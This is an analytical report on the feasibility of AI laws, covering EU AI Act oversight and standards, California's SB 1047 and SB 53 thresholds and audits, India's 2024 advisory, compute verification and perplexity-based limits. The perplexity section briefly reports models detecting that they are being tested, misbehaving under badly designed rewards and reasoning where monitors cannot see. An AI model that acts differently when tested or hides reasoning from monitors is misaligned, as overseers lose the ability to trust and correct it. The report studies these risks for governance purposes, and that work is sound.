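For example, a bank might explain its loan software by saying that it rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. If the software also weighs hundreds of other details, the rule will be wrong about some applicants. The bank could add exceptions until the rule was always right, but the rule would then be about as complicated as the software.

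The theorem holds under its assumptions, but those assumptions limit its usefulness to a regulator. It rules out only perfect agreement, so an explanation that is wrong about one applicant in a billion counts as a failure. Program length is also a poor measure of how easily people understand something, since a long list of plain rules can be easier to follow than a few lines of code. People often want an explanation of one decision, which Rao shows can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if her debts had been €2,000 lower, which can be exactly right for her even if it would be wrong for the next applicant.

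Rao also argues that no law can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The final Article 14 does not require all three, but it does require that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available".

The article still requires a lot of the companies that supply high-risk systems. They must design them so that overseers can:

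- monitor the system and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- disregard or reverse a decision
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

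An inspector can easily spot a missing stop button. To check whether overseers properly understand a system, the inspector could ask them when it tends to fail and compare their answers with the developer's test results. The inspector could also give them 200 old cases in which the system is known to have made 20 mistakes, and count how many of those mistakes they catch.

The system's logs may provide even stronger evidence. If a system makes mistakes in 3% of cases and the overseers have approved all of its last 10,000 recommendations, they have probably let through about 300 mistakes. The supplier may not be to blame, because its duty is to make proper oversight possible, and the overseers may have ignored clear instructions. But if the instructions left out the 3% error rate, or the screen showed only a recommendation and an "approve" button, the inspector would have a good case against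 the supplier.

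## Registers and licences for AI models

A law that requires AI models to be registered or licensed has to define what counts as one model and what triggers the requirement. The trigger has to be measurable, and officials need a way to find developers who don't comply. Guha and colleagues doubted that regulators could do this for general-purpose models. California's SB 1047 is a good test of their doubts, because legislators rewrote its definitions several times in 2024.

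### What counts as one model

AI models are harder to register than cars. Each car is a separate object with a number stamped on its frame, while a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy perfectly or alter slightly. An agency could identify the file by its cryptographic hash, but changing a single parameter changes the hash. So does quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers so that it fits on a smaller computer. A popular open-weight model may therefore exist as thousands of files that behave almost identically but have different hashes.

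Hosted models are hard to count because developers update them often. If each update adds 2% of the original training compute, no single update looks like a new model, but after 50 updates the total compute has doubled.

The European Commission addressed this in guidelines it published in July 2025. Under them, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run, in which it learns to predict text, and includes everything the same company later does to it. The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 left the decision to developers. They had to publish how they decided when they had changed a model enough to assess it again, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Any company can meet that requirement, though two companies might treat the same update differently.

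### One fine-tuned model under three drafts

Changes that other people make to a model are harder to regulate because the law has to decide who is responsible for the result. The California bill published in February 2024 counted every "modified or unmodified copy" of a model as a derivative and excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. It placed the main duties on the developers of original models.

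Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations when computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, so the training costs $150 million. A second company later fine-tunes the model with 4 × 10^25 operations. By then, computing costs a fifth as much, so the fine-tuning costs $8 million.

| Version | When fine-tuning creates a new covered model | Status of the fine-tuned model | Who is responsible for it |
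|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Never | Derivative | Original developer |
| June 2024 | At 3 × 10^25 operations or more | New covered model | Second company |
| August 2024 | At 3 × 10^25 operations or more, if the cost also exceeds $10 million | Derivative | Original developer |

The February rule was simple, but it held the original developer responsible for changes of any size. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June version, which moved responsibility to whoever did a large amount of further training. In August, Wiener added the $10 million minimum to protect people who build on open models. Calvin explained that no agency could change the minimum.

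The minimum had the side effect of determining when the original developer stopped being responsible. As computing gets cheaper, $10 million buys more of it. If prices fell to a twentieth of those in the example, a company could fine-tune the model with nearly 2 × 10^26 operations, more than the original training used, and the result would still be a derivative.

Calvin also pointed out that an open model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before someone downloads it. Nobody can measure that earlier work from the weights, so the August text made the rule feasible by requiring people to count only their own fine-tuning. But if two unconnected companies each spent $8 million fine-tuning the same model, one after the other, neither would become its developer, and the original developer would remain responsible for it. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop people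 from deliberately splitting the work.

None of the drafts dealt properly with merging, in which someone combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them. Averaging two versions of a model with a trillion parameters takes about two trillion operations, and the fine-tuning threshold was roughly 15 trillion times higher. If two companies had each fine-tuned the same model enough to count as the developer of its own version, and a student then averaged the weights of the two versions, the result would apparently be a derivative of both. The bill had no rule for dividing responsibility between the companies.

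### The EU's one-third rule

The Commission's guidelines use a proportion instead of a fixed amount. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The second company in the example used about 27%, so it would not become the provider of a new model.

If a company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold. For the most capable models, which the AI Act presumes to pose "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, the limit is then about 3.3 × 10^24. The same fine-tuning would be 12 times over this limit, and the second company would become a provider. Its legal status would therefore depend on whether the original developer had disclosed enough information to estimate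 the compute.

People can often make a fair estimate of the training compute of an open-weight model. They can count the parameters themselves, so they need only the number of training tokens to use the rule of thumb described earlier. Developers do not always publish that number.

Both the EU and California measured how much work went into changing a model. This is a poor guide to how much the change matters, as the Assembly committee's figures for GPT-4 suggest.

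### Setting the threshold

SB 1047 also needed a rule for which original models to cover. The February draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The awkward phrase "in 2024" probably meant that the law would keep covering models as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if better methods later let developers train such models with less compute.

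The benchmark threshold would have accounted for improving algorithms, but developers could not have applied it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in June that the bill concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so there were no benchmark scores to compare a new model with. A developer would also have had to predict its model's scores before training. A score below the threshold would not alone have exempted a model, because the bill also covered lower-scoring models "of otherwise similar general capability". Because the standard was fixed at 2024 levels, the law would have covered more and more ordinary models as the field improved.

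By June, the bill instead covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A developer can estimate both figures from its training plan, and a start-up with a $20 million budget could be certain that the bill did not cover its model.

The cost test also meant that models would fall outside the law as computing got cheaper. At half the price in the example, the original training run would cost $75 million, and the model would no longer be covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. Mowshowitz expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by then, so the agency could have raised the effective threshold but not lowered it.

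The July 2025 draft of SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the cost test. It let the state's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" from 2027. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general had to consider whether developers could tell before training or deployment that the law would cover them, how complex that judgment was, and whether outsiders could verify it.

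These criteria are sensible, and they help explain why legislators prefer compute to benchmark scores, which are available only after training. Revenue meets all three even better because companies already have audited accounts, and the committee proposed adding a minimum of $100 million a year. But revenue has little to do with danger, and this minimum would have exempted a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and nothing to sell.

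The draft also barred the attorney general from adding small developers to the definition. If these developers turned out to create substantial catastrophic risks, the attorney general had to report this to the legislature.

### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed recent gains largely to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figures include the later stages of training as well as pretraining.

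As signed, SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is a serious problem for the law, because Anthropic would not have had to publish a report for most of its new models. However, a commenter replying to backslashN thought that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, might well have exceeded that threshold.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, though he acknowledged that he could not see the other developers' figures. The expected effect on Anthropic makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

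*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites researchers who instead recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because developers keep using more compute. Both proposals respond to real trends, since a fixed threshold covers too many models as training runs grow and misses capable ones as training becomes more efficient.

### India's permission requirement

India briefly tried a permission requirement with no numerical threshold. On 1 March 2024, after a dispute over what Google's Gemini had written about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to online platforms. Platforms were to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. They also had to label the output as possibly wrong and report to the ministry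 within 15 days.

The ministry did not define "unreliable". Every language model makes mistakes, so on a literal reading every chatbot needed permission. The advisory also contained no application procedure, no tests for a model to pass and no deadline for a decision, so a company that asked for permission could not know what it had to do to get it.

Entrepreneurs reacted angrily. Aravind Srinivas, who runs an American AI search company, called the advisory a "bad move". Lawyers questioned whether the ministry could create a licensing system through an advisory, since the rules it relied on covered platforms' responsibility for online content. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for technology, replied that the requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, but the text did not exempt start-ups.

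On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped both the permission requirement and the 15-day report. Platforms could offer under-tested or unreliable models as long as they labelled the output as possibly wrong, and the ministry suggested informing users through a pop-up or similar notice. Any platform could do this, but users learned very little from the label because it was equally true of the best and worst models. The ministry could have kept some oversight by asking large platforms to notify it of new models, which requires no judgment about reliability.

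### Checking reported compute

Even a clear threshold depends on developers reporting their compute use accurately. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent way to verify how much compute a developer had used. He reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware and rated how close each was to practical use. He based the ratings on published research rather than new tests, and where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious one.

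The most practical evidence comes from ordinary business records. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents, and for how long, for billing. Ansari rated these records as usable now, along with physical inspections of data centres and rough monitoring of electricity use.

Such records show how many chips a customer used but not how much computation the chips performed. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. If they average 40% of that speed, they perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold in SB 53. At 30%, the total is about 7.8 × 10^25, which is below it. An inspector would need the developer's logs to tell the difference, and would also have to separate the final training run from experiments and failed attempts on the same chips.

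Software can help identify AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In research that Ansari cites, it did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. It was less accurate when customers divided training between cloud companies, and nobody had systematically tested it on customers who were trying to disguise their work.

SB 1047 would have used cloud companies to find developers who did not report themselves. The June version required operators of large computing clusters to record who their customers were and why they wanted the computing, assess whether they intended to train a covered model, and keep the records for seven years. A cluster counted as large if it had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second and sufficiently fast connections between its machines. At full capacity, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

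A customer could avoid these checks by using several smaller clusters. This is difficult for frontier models, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but those models are much smaller than the leading ones. Developers with their own data centres are a more immediate gap, because they don't bill anyone for the computing they use.

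A meter inside each chip would cover them too. Nvidia's H100 chips already count operations, but the counters were designed to find faults, and Ansari considers them easy to tamper with. He cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Methods for proving cryptographically how a developer trained a model also need more research. A law that required either today would be technically infeasible, but it could feasibly require developers to report their compute and keep supporting records, and inspectors could then check a sample.

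### Perplexity as a limit on capability

If compute no longer tracks capability closely, regulators and companies need another measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The proposal was for an agreement between AI companies, not a bill, but any law that replaced the compute threshold would face similar measurement problems.

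At each point in a text, a model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. For a text of T tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)/T

A lower score is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% scores about 0.69. Developers also call this measure pretraining loss because they calculate it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

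Pachocki published OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5 and suggested "common limits" that companies would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He expected new transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's scores had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

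A company can easily measure its own score, but comparing scores between companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose one company divides a passage into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, for a total of 1,040. Another divides it into 2,000 tokens and scores 0.6, for a total of 1,200. The second company has the lower score per token, but its higher total shows that its model is worse at predicting the passage. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. They were right, because companies can divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens.

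The choice of test text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI used private code from its own systems, which its models had not seen in training. If OpenAI shared that code, other companies could train on it and the test would lose its value. An independent evaluator could keep a test text secret and run every company's model on it, but the evaluator would need access to models that companies guard closely.

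Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised perplexity as a research tool, published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit.

First, it does not account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 describes Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models using Anthropic's version of an index combining many capability tests.

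| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. The capability index is Anthropic's own, but the perplexity scores are OpenAI's, and the difference in capability between the two models is large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found something similar: among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov was unsure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

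Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could cheat easily. A company could make its pretraining score look worse, and so stay within the limit, by changing how it finishes pretraining, without making the final product much weaker. To look worse on general capability tests, by contrast, it would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results.

The third is that a cap might push companies towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with scores from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence because there were only four models and the largest was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite concern, that models with stronger pretraining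 can do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot see it.

Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would examine unreleased models. This would give a better picture of what a model can do, but most of the results would arrive only after training. A law triggered by these results could require a developer to register a finished model or get a licence before releasing it, but the developer would not know in advance whether it needed permission to train.

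## Laws that rely on standards and auditors not yet in place

A company may be unable to comply with an AI law, even after doing its own part, until someone else acts. If a law requires a certificate from an accredited auditor, a developer with a safe model cannot release it until an agency has accredited an auditor. Compliance may also depend on an unfinished technical standard, a test laboratory that does not exist, or an agency with too few staff to answer applications. The EU postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems in 2026 because standards and national authorities were late. California legislators planned to require audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, but later dropped the requirement.

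These institutions often depend on each other. In the EU, a national authority has to designate an assessment body before that body can certify an AI system, and the body needs criteria to apply. If the authority is a year late, the certificates will be late too, and the developer can't prevent this by hiring more engineers.

### What harmonised standards are for

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set only general requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An engineer cannot tell from these requirements whether software that wrongly rejects 4% of qualified job applicants is accurate enough.

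The EU usually leaves such details to harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describe the process:

1. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard.
2. A committee of experts drafts it, and the organisations' national members comment on the draft in a public "enquiry" and normally vote on the final version.
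3. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

Companies do not have to use these standards. A company could test its recruitment software thoroughly, document the results and argue that the software's accuracy was appropriate. Most of the high-risk duties were therefore technically feasible without standards, but a company could not be confident that a regulator would agree with its choices.

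For some products, a missing standard can rule out self-certification. Certain EU product laws let manufacturers certify their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards, or specifications written by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise the product must go to a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. A shortage of standards can therefore increase demand for assessors, who may also be in short supply.

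### How the standards fell behind

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. Legislators did not finish the Act until 2024, so the committee began with a text that was still changing. The Commission later revised its request to match the final law. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

With less than ten months left, the standards organisations adopted what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its enquiry, the organisations would skip the formal vote and address comments in the next version. Even with these measures, they aimed to finish only in the last quarter of 2026, after the duties were due to begin.

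Catalogue entries for three of the standards, including CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* on logging and *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, show how far each had fallen behind schedule.

| Standard | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | September 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | August 2025 | May 2026 | Planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | February 2025 | May 2026 | Planned for May 2027 |

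The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went to enquiry in May 2026.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was published six months before the January 2027 date planned in CEN-CENELEC's late-2025 entry, *prEN 18286*. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* records that the standard still went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June. It became the first harmonised standard for the Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

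EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which requires companies to have a quality management system. The standard covers how a company organises, controls and documents its work. A company that follows it will have a procedure for checking accuracy but may still not know how accurate its software has to be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

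The number of published documents is not a good measure of progress either. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 documents published by the AI committee and 35 under development, but the published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

Working faster may also make it harder for outsiders to follow or influence the drafting. A small group can write more quickly than a large committee, but charities and small companies then see a draft only after most of the choices have been made. CEN and CENELEC said in advance that the working groups and the public would still be able to comment. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because the standards may settle questions about fairness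 and acceptable error that legislators left open.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. They would begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Parliament and the Council kept these deadlines but dropped the condition about readiness, so the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

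The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties would have applied.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that standards, guidance, the Commission's own specifications and the national authorities were all late. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would endanger the effective application of the rules and could significantly raise costs. They did not claim that compliance would have been impossible for companies.

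Digital rights and consumer groups opposed the delay, arguing that it would leave people unprotected against systems that were already making decisions about them. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities suggested that legislators consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. This was sensible because some duties depend less on standards than others. A company can write honest instructions or record a system's decisions without a standard, but it has more need of one when deciding how accurate the system should be.

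The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. A company that sells the first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to sell that first copy before August 2026. The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design, which software companies often do, but the company will usually be the first to judge whether a change is significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

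### Assessors, agencies and the new dates

The Omnibus tries to prevent a shortage of assessors by letting notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices also assess the AI in those products, subject to certain conditions. These bodies must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A recital describes their temporary power as lasting 18 months, which would end it six months before the duties for products begin. But the binding article sets only the application deadline, so a body that applies in time can probably continue assessing AI after the 18 months.

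The law does less to secure staff. It states that the Commission's AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office's resources will depend on the annual budget.

The standards for recruitment software and similar systems may be ready in time, but with little time to spare. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to recognition as a harmonised standard. If the logging standard is published on 30 May 2027 and takes equally long, companies will be able to rely on it from about the beginning of September, three months before the duties apply. They can prepare from the draft, but a bad result in the enquiry or an objection from the Commission could cause delays that use up those three months.

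AI in regulated products has eight more months to comply but also depends on more standards. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with existing product laws. Under its recitals, these should build on the Act's own harmonised standards, most of which are unfinished.

### "Covered guidance" in California

The February 2024 version of California's SB 1047 required developers to implement all "covered guidance". This included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency), guidance from a state agency that the bill would create, and the safety practices of companies with comparable models.

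The state agency would not have issued any guidance by the first day, so a developer would have had nothing to implement at first. But the developer could not have known what the agency would publish later, possibly halfway through a training run. Other companies' practices could conflict with each other. One company might keep its weights secret for safety while another published them so that outsiders could look for faults, and no developer could do both.

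Ball's objection that the bill mandated nonexistent safety standards applies most strongly to this wording. He repeated it in August, when the bill only required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from reputable bodies. Developers can consider whatever guidance exists, but Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that he expected the state's guidelines to become rules in practice.

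SB 53 requires even less. Large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks, but they can say so if there are few standards to incorporate.

### Audits that California planned and dropped

The audit duty changed more often than the rest of SB 1047, and its starting date moved in both directions.

| Text | Duty | Start |
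|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early June 2024 | None; the state would accredit auditors for voluntary audits | – |
| SB 1047, committee amendments, June 2024 | Certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model | 2028 |
| SB 1047, as passed, August 2024 | Yearly independent audit | 2026 |
| SB 53, committee amendments, July 2025 | Yearly independent audit of the developer's safety protocol | 2030 |
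| SB 53, as signed, September 2025 | None; developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | – |

The certificate requirement was the riskiest version because it could have unintentionally banned all releases of covered models if the state had accredited nobody by January 2028. The August text removed this risk by no longer requiring a certificate before release. But it gave the state until January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits, a year after the audit requirement took effect. The first auditors would have had to rely on their own view of best practice. Ball thought annual audits might be a good idea in the long run, but wanted the federal government to regulate the new auditing market.

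When legislators returned to the subject in 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged complaints that there were too few qualified evaluators, no agreed evaluation standards, and obstacles to accessing models. It answered that governments should encourage markets that serve the public when economic forces do not, and that a duty starting in 2030 would give auditors a four-year "runway". It also compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams.

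Four years may have been longer than necessary. The auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge that. If a company promises to test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons, an auditor can ask for the test records without a general standard of safety. The requirement would also have covered few companies. Ten developers would have needed ten audits a year, which a few auditing firms could have done if they could hire the right experts and get access to the models.

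Legislators removed the audits in September 2025, before the bill's final passage. New York later did the same when it amended the RAISE Act.

### Whether the deadline or the standard should come first

Supporters of early deadlines argue that standards bodies move slowly without pressure to hurry. Opponents reply that companies cannot meet a deadline if the standards are not ready.

The European case gives the supporters some evidence, because the standards organisations took exceptional measures only when the legal deadline was less than ten months away. But that deadline had been in the Act since 2024, and the standards were still not ready in time. One likely reason is that the penalties for missing it would have fallen on companies that sell AI systems, not on the standards organisations.

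Work on the standards also continued after the Commission proposed the delay. EN 18286 came out ahead of schedule, and three other drafts reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, the same month negotiators agreed on the new dates. This counts against the fear that work would stop as soon as legislators considered postponing the duties. It does not show that deadlines are unnecessary, because the experts could not be sure that the delay would pass in time.

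Under the Commission's original plan, finishing the standards would have brought the starting date forward, which might have weakened the incentive to finish them. Companies send experts to the committee, and a company that disliked the duties would have had a reason to let the drafts run late. The delay need not have been deliberate, since an expert with a full-time job can delay a draft just by missing meetings. Fixed dates remove this reason for delay unless companies expect another postponement, which is easier to imagine after the first.

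As a partial remedy, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies are late or their work is inadequate. These specifications give companies the same legal presumption of compliance as standards do. The Commission had not used this power for the high-risk duties when legislators postponed them. It was also late with its own guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act required them by February 2026, but the law firm Arthur Cox was still describing a draft in June.

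California offers less evidence because none of its audit requirements took effect. A requirement starting in 2030 would have tested whether a legal duty set years in advance could create an auditing industry, since auditing firms would have known when they would have customers. Under the signed law, demand depends on whether developers choose to hire outside evaluators. Developers must disclose how much they used them, even if they used none.

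## How objections became amendments

Legislators learned about infeasible clauses from committee staff, companies, academics, open-source developers and campaign groups. The best-documented case is California's SB 1047. In July 2024 Anthropic sent legislators a detailed list of requests, and about three weeks later Senator Wiener amended the bill. Some amendments replaced duties that no developer could meet, and others relaxed duties that developers could have met but disliked.

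### Who raised the objections

In California, companies and trade associations mostly wrote to legislative committees, whose staff quoted and assessed the letters in public analyses. The staff also found problems themselves. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noticed that SB 1047 exempted derivative models from most of its requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer could have escaped them by copying its own model to different hardware. The committee closed this loophole, which made the bill stricter.

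Academics disagreed about the bill. Fei-Fei Li criticized the shutdown clause, but Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, praised the bill for not imposing rigid testing methods. Wiener said that two provisions reflected the concerns of open-source developers: one set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, and the other limited key requirements to models that a developer controlled.

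People who wanted stricter rules raised feasibility objections too. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, pointed out that early tests could hardly show whether a cyberattack would cause $500 million of damage. Testers might find that a model can break into a power company's controls, but they cannot tell how much the resulting blackout would cost. The institute wanted to remove the $500 million minimum so that the bill would cover smaller attacks, but legislators kept it.

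The EU uses formal consultations. After the European Commission (2026) published the second draft of its code of practice on marking AI content, participants and observers had until 30 March 2026 to comment in writing. The final code, published in June, softened some of the first draft's obligations, according to the law firm Freshfields. Readers cannot tell from the drafts alone whose comments led to which change.

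### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that the state should not prescribe safety measures when nobody yet knew which ones worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own safety plans and to share liability if a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe. It did not claim that SB 1047 as a whole was impossible to comply with, since it had already applied its own policy to two major launches and considered the burden reasonable.

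The table compares its main requests with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that passed.

| Anthropic's request | Bill as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging "reasonable care" | One of four listed considerations | Adopted |
| Remove the rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Removed | Adopted |
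| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Adopted |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Specific tests recorded before release instead of before training, but still in enough detail to repeat | Altered |
| Before any harm occurs, enforce only against missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties mostly limited to actual harm or imminent threats, but court orders possible for any violation | Altered |
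| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency took over its main powers | Altered |
| Make a company responsible for a model it fine-tunes at a cost above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a minimum amount of compute | Altered |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | Refused |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Kept | Refused |
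| Remove the "vague catch-all" category of critical harm | Kept | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report problems with safety plans | Broader protection kept, with fewer duties for contractors | Mostly refused |

Some of the changes mattered a lot. If the original model had cost $1 billion, Anthropic's version would have made a second company responsible only after that company spent $100 million fine-tuning it. Under the final bill, spending $10 million could be enough.

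Legislators also gave "reasonable care" a larger role than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic wanted courts to consider, after a catastrophe, whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill, so developers would have had to take such care before anything went wrong.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain, and called the burden feasible for companies like itself. Wiener acknowledged that he had not accepted all of Anthropic's changes, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

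### How much the technical arguments mattered

The sponsors gave technical reasons for only some of the August amendments, such as the new standard of care and the later deadline for specifying tests. Calvin attributed the removal of the Frontier Model Division to worries about "excessive institutional overhead" and the limits on penalties to worries about premature enforcement, and neither change made an infeasible requirement feasible.

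Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did several prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment. The bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills will cost the state, so there was also a budgetary reason to remove the new agency from it. Because these pressures favored similar changes, nobody can separate their effect on most of the August amendments from that of Anthropic's arguments.

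The June amendments are better evidence that technical arguments mattered. The Assembly committee accepted the California Chamber of Commerce's "catch-22" objection but responded by removing the exemption for models that were not dangerous. A committee that only wanted to please the industry would have made the exemption easier to get.

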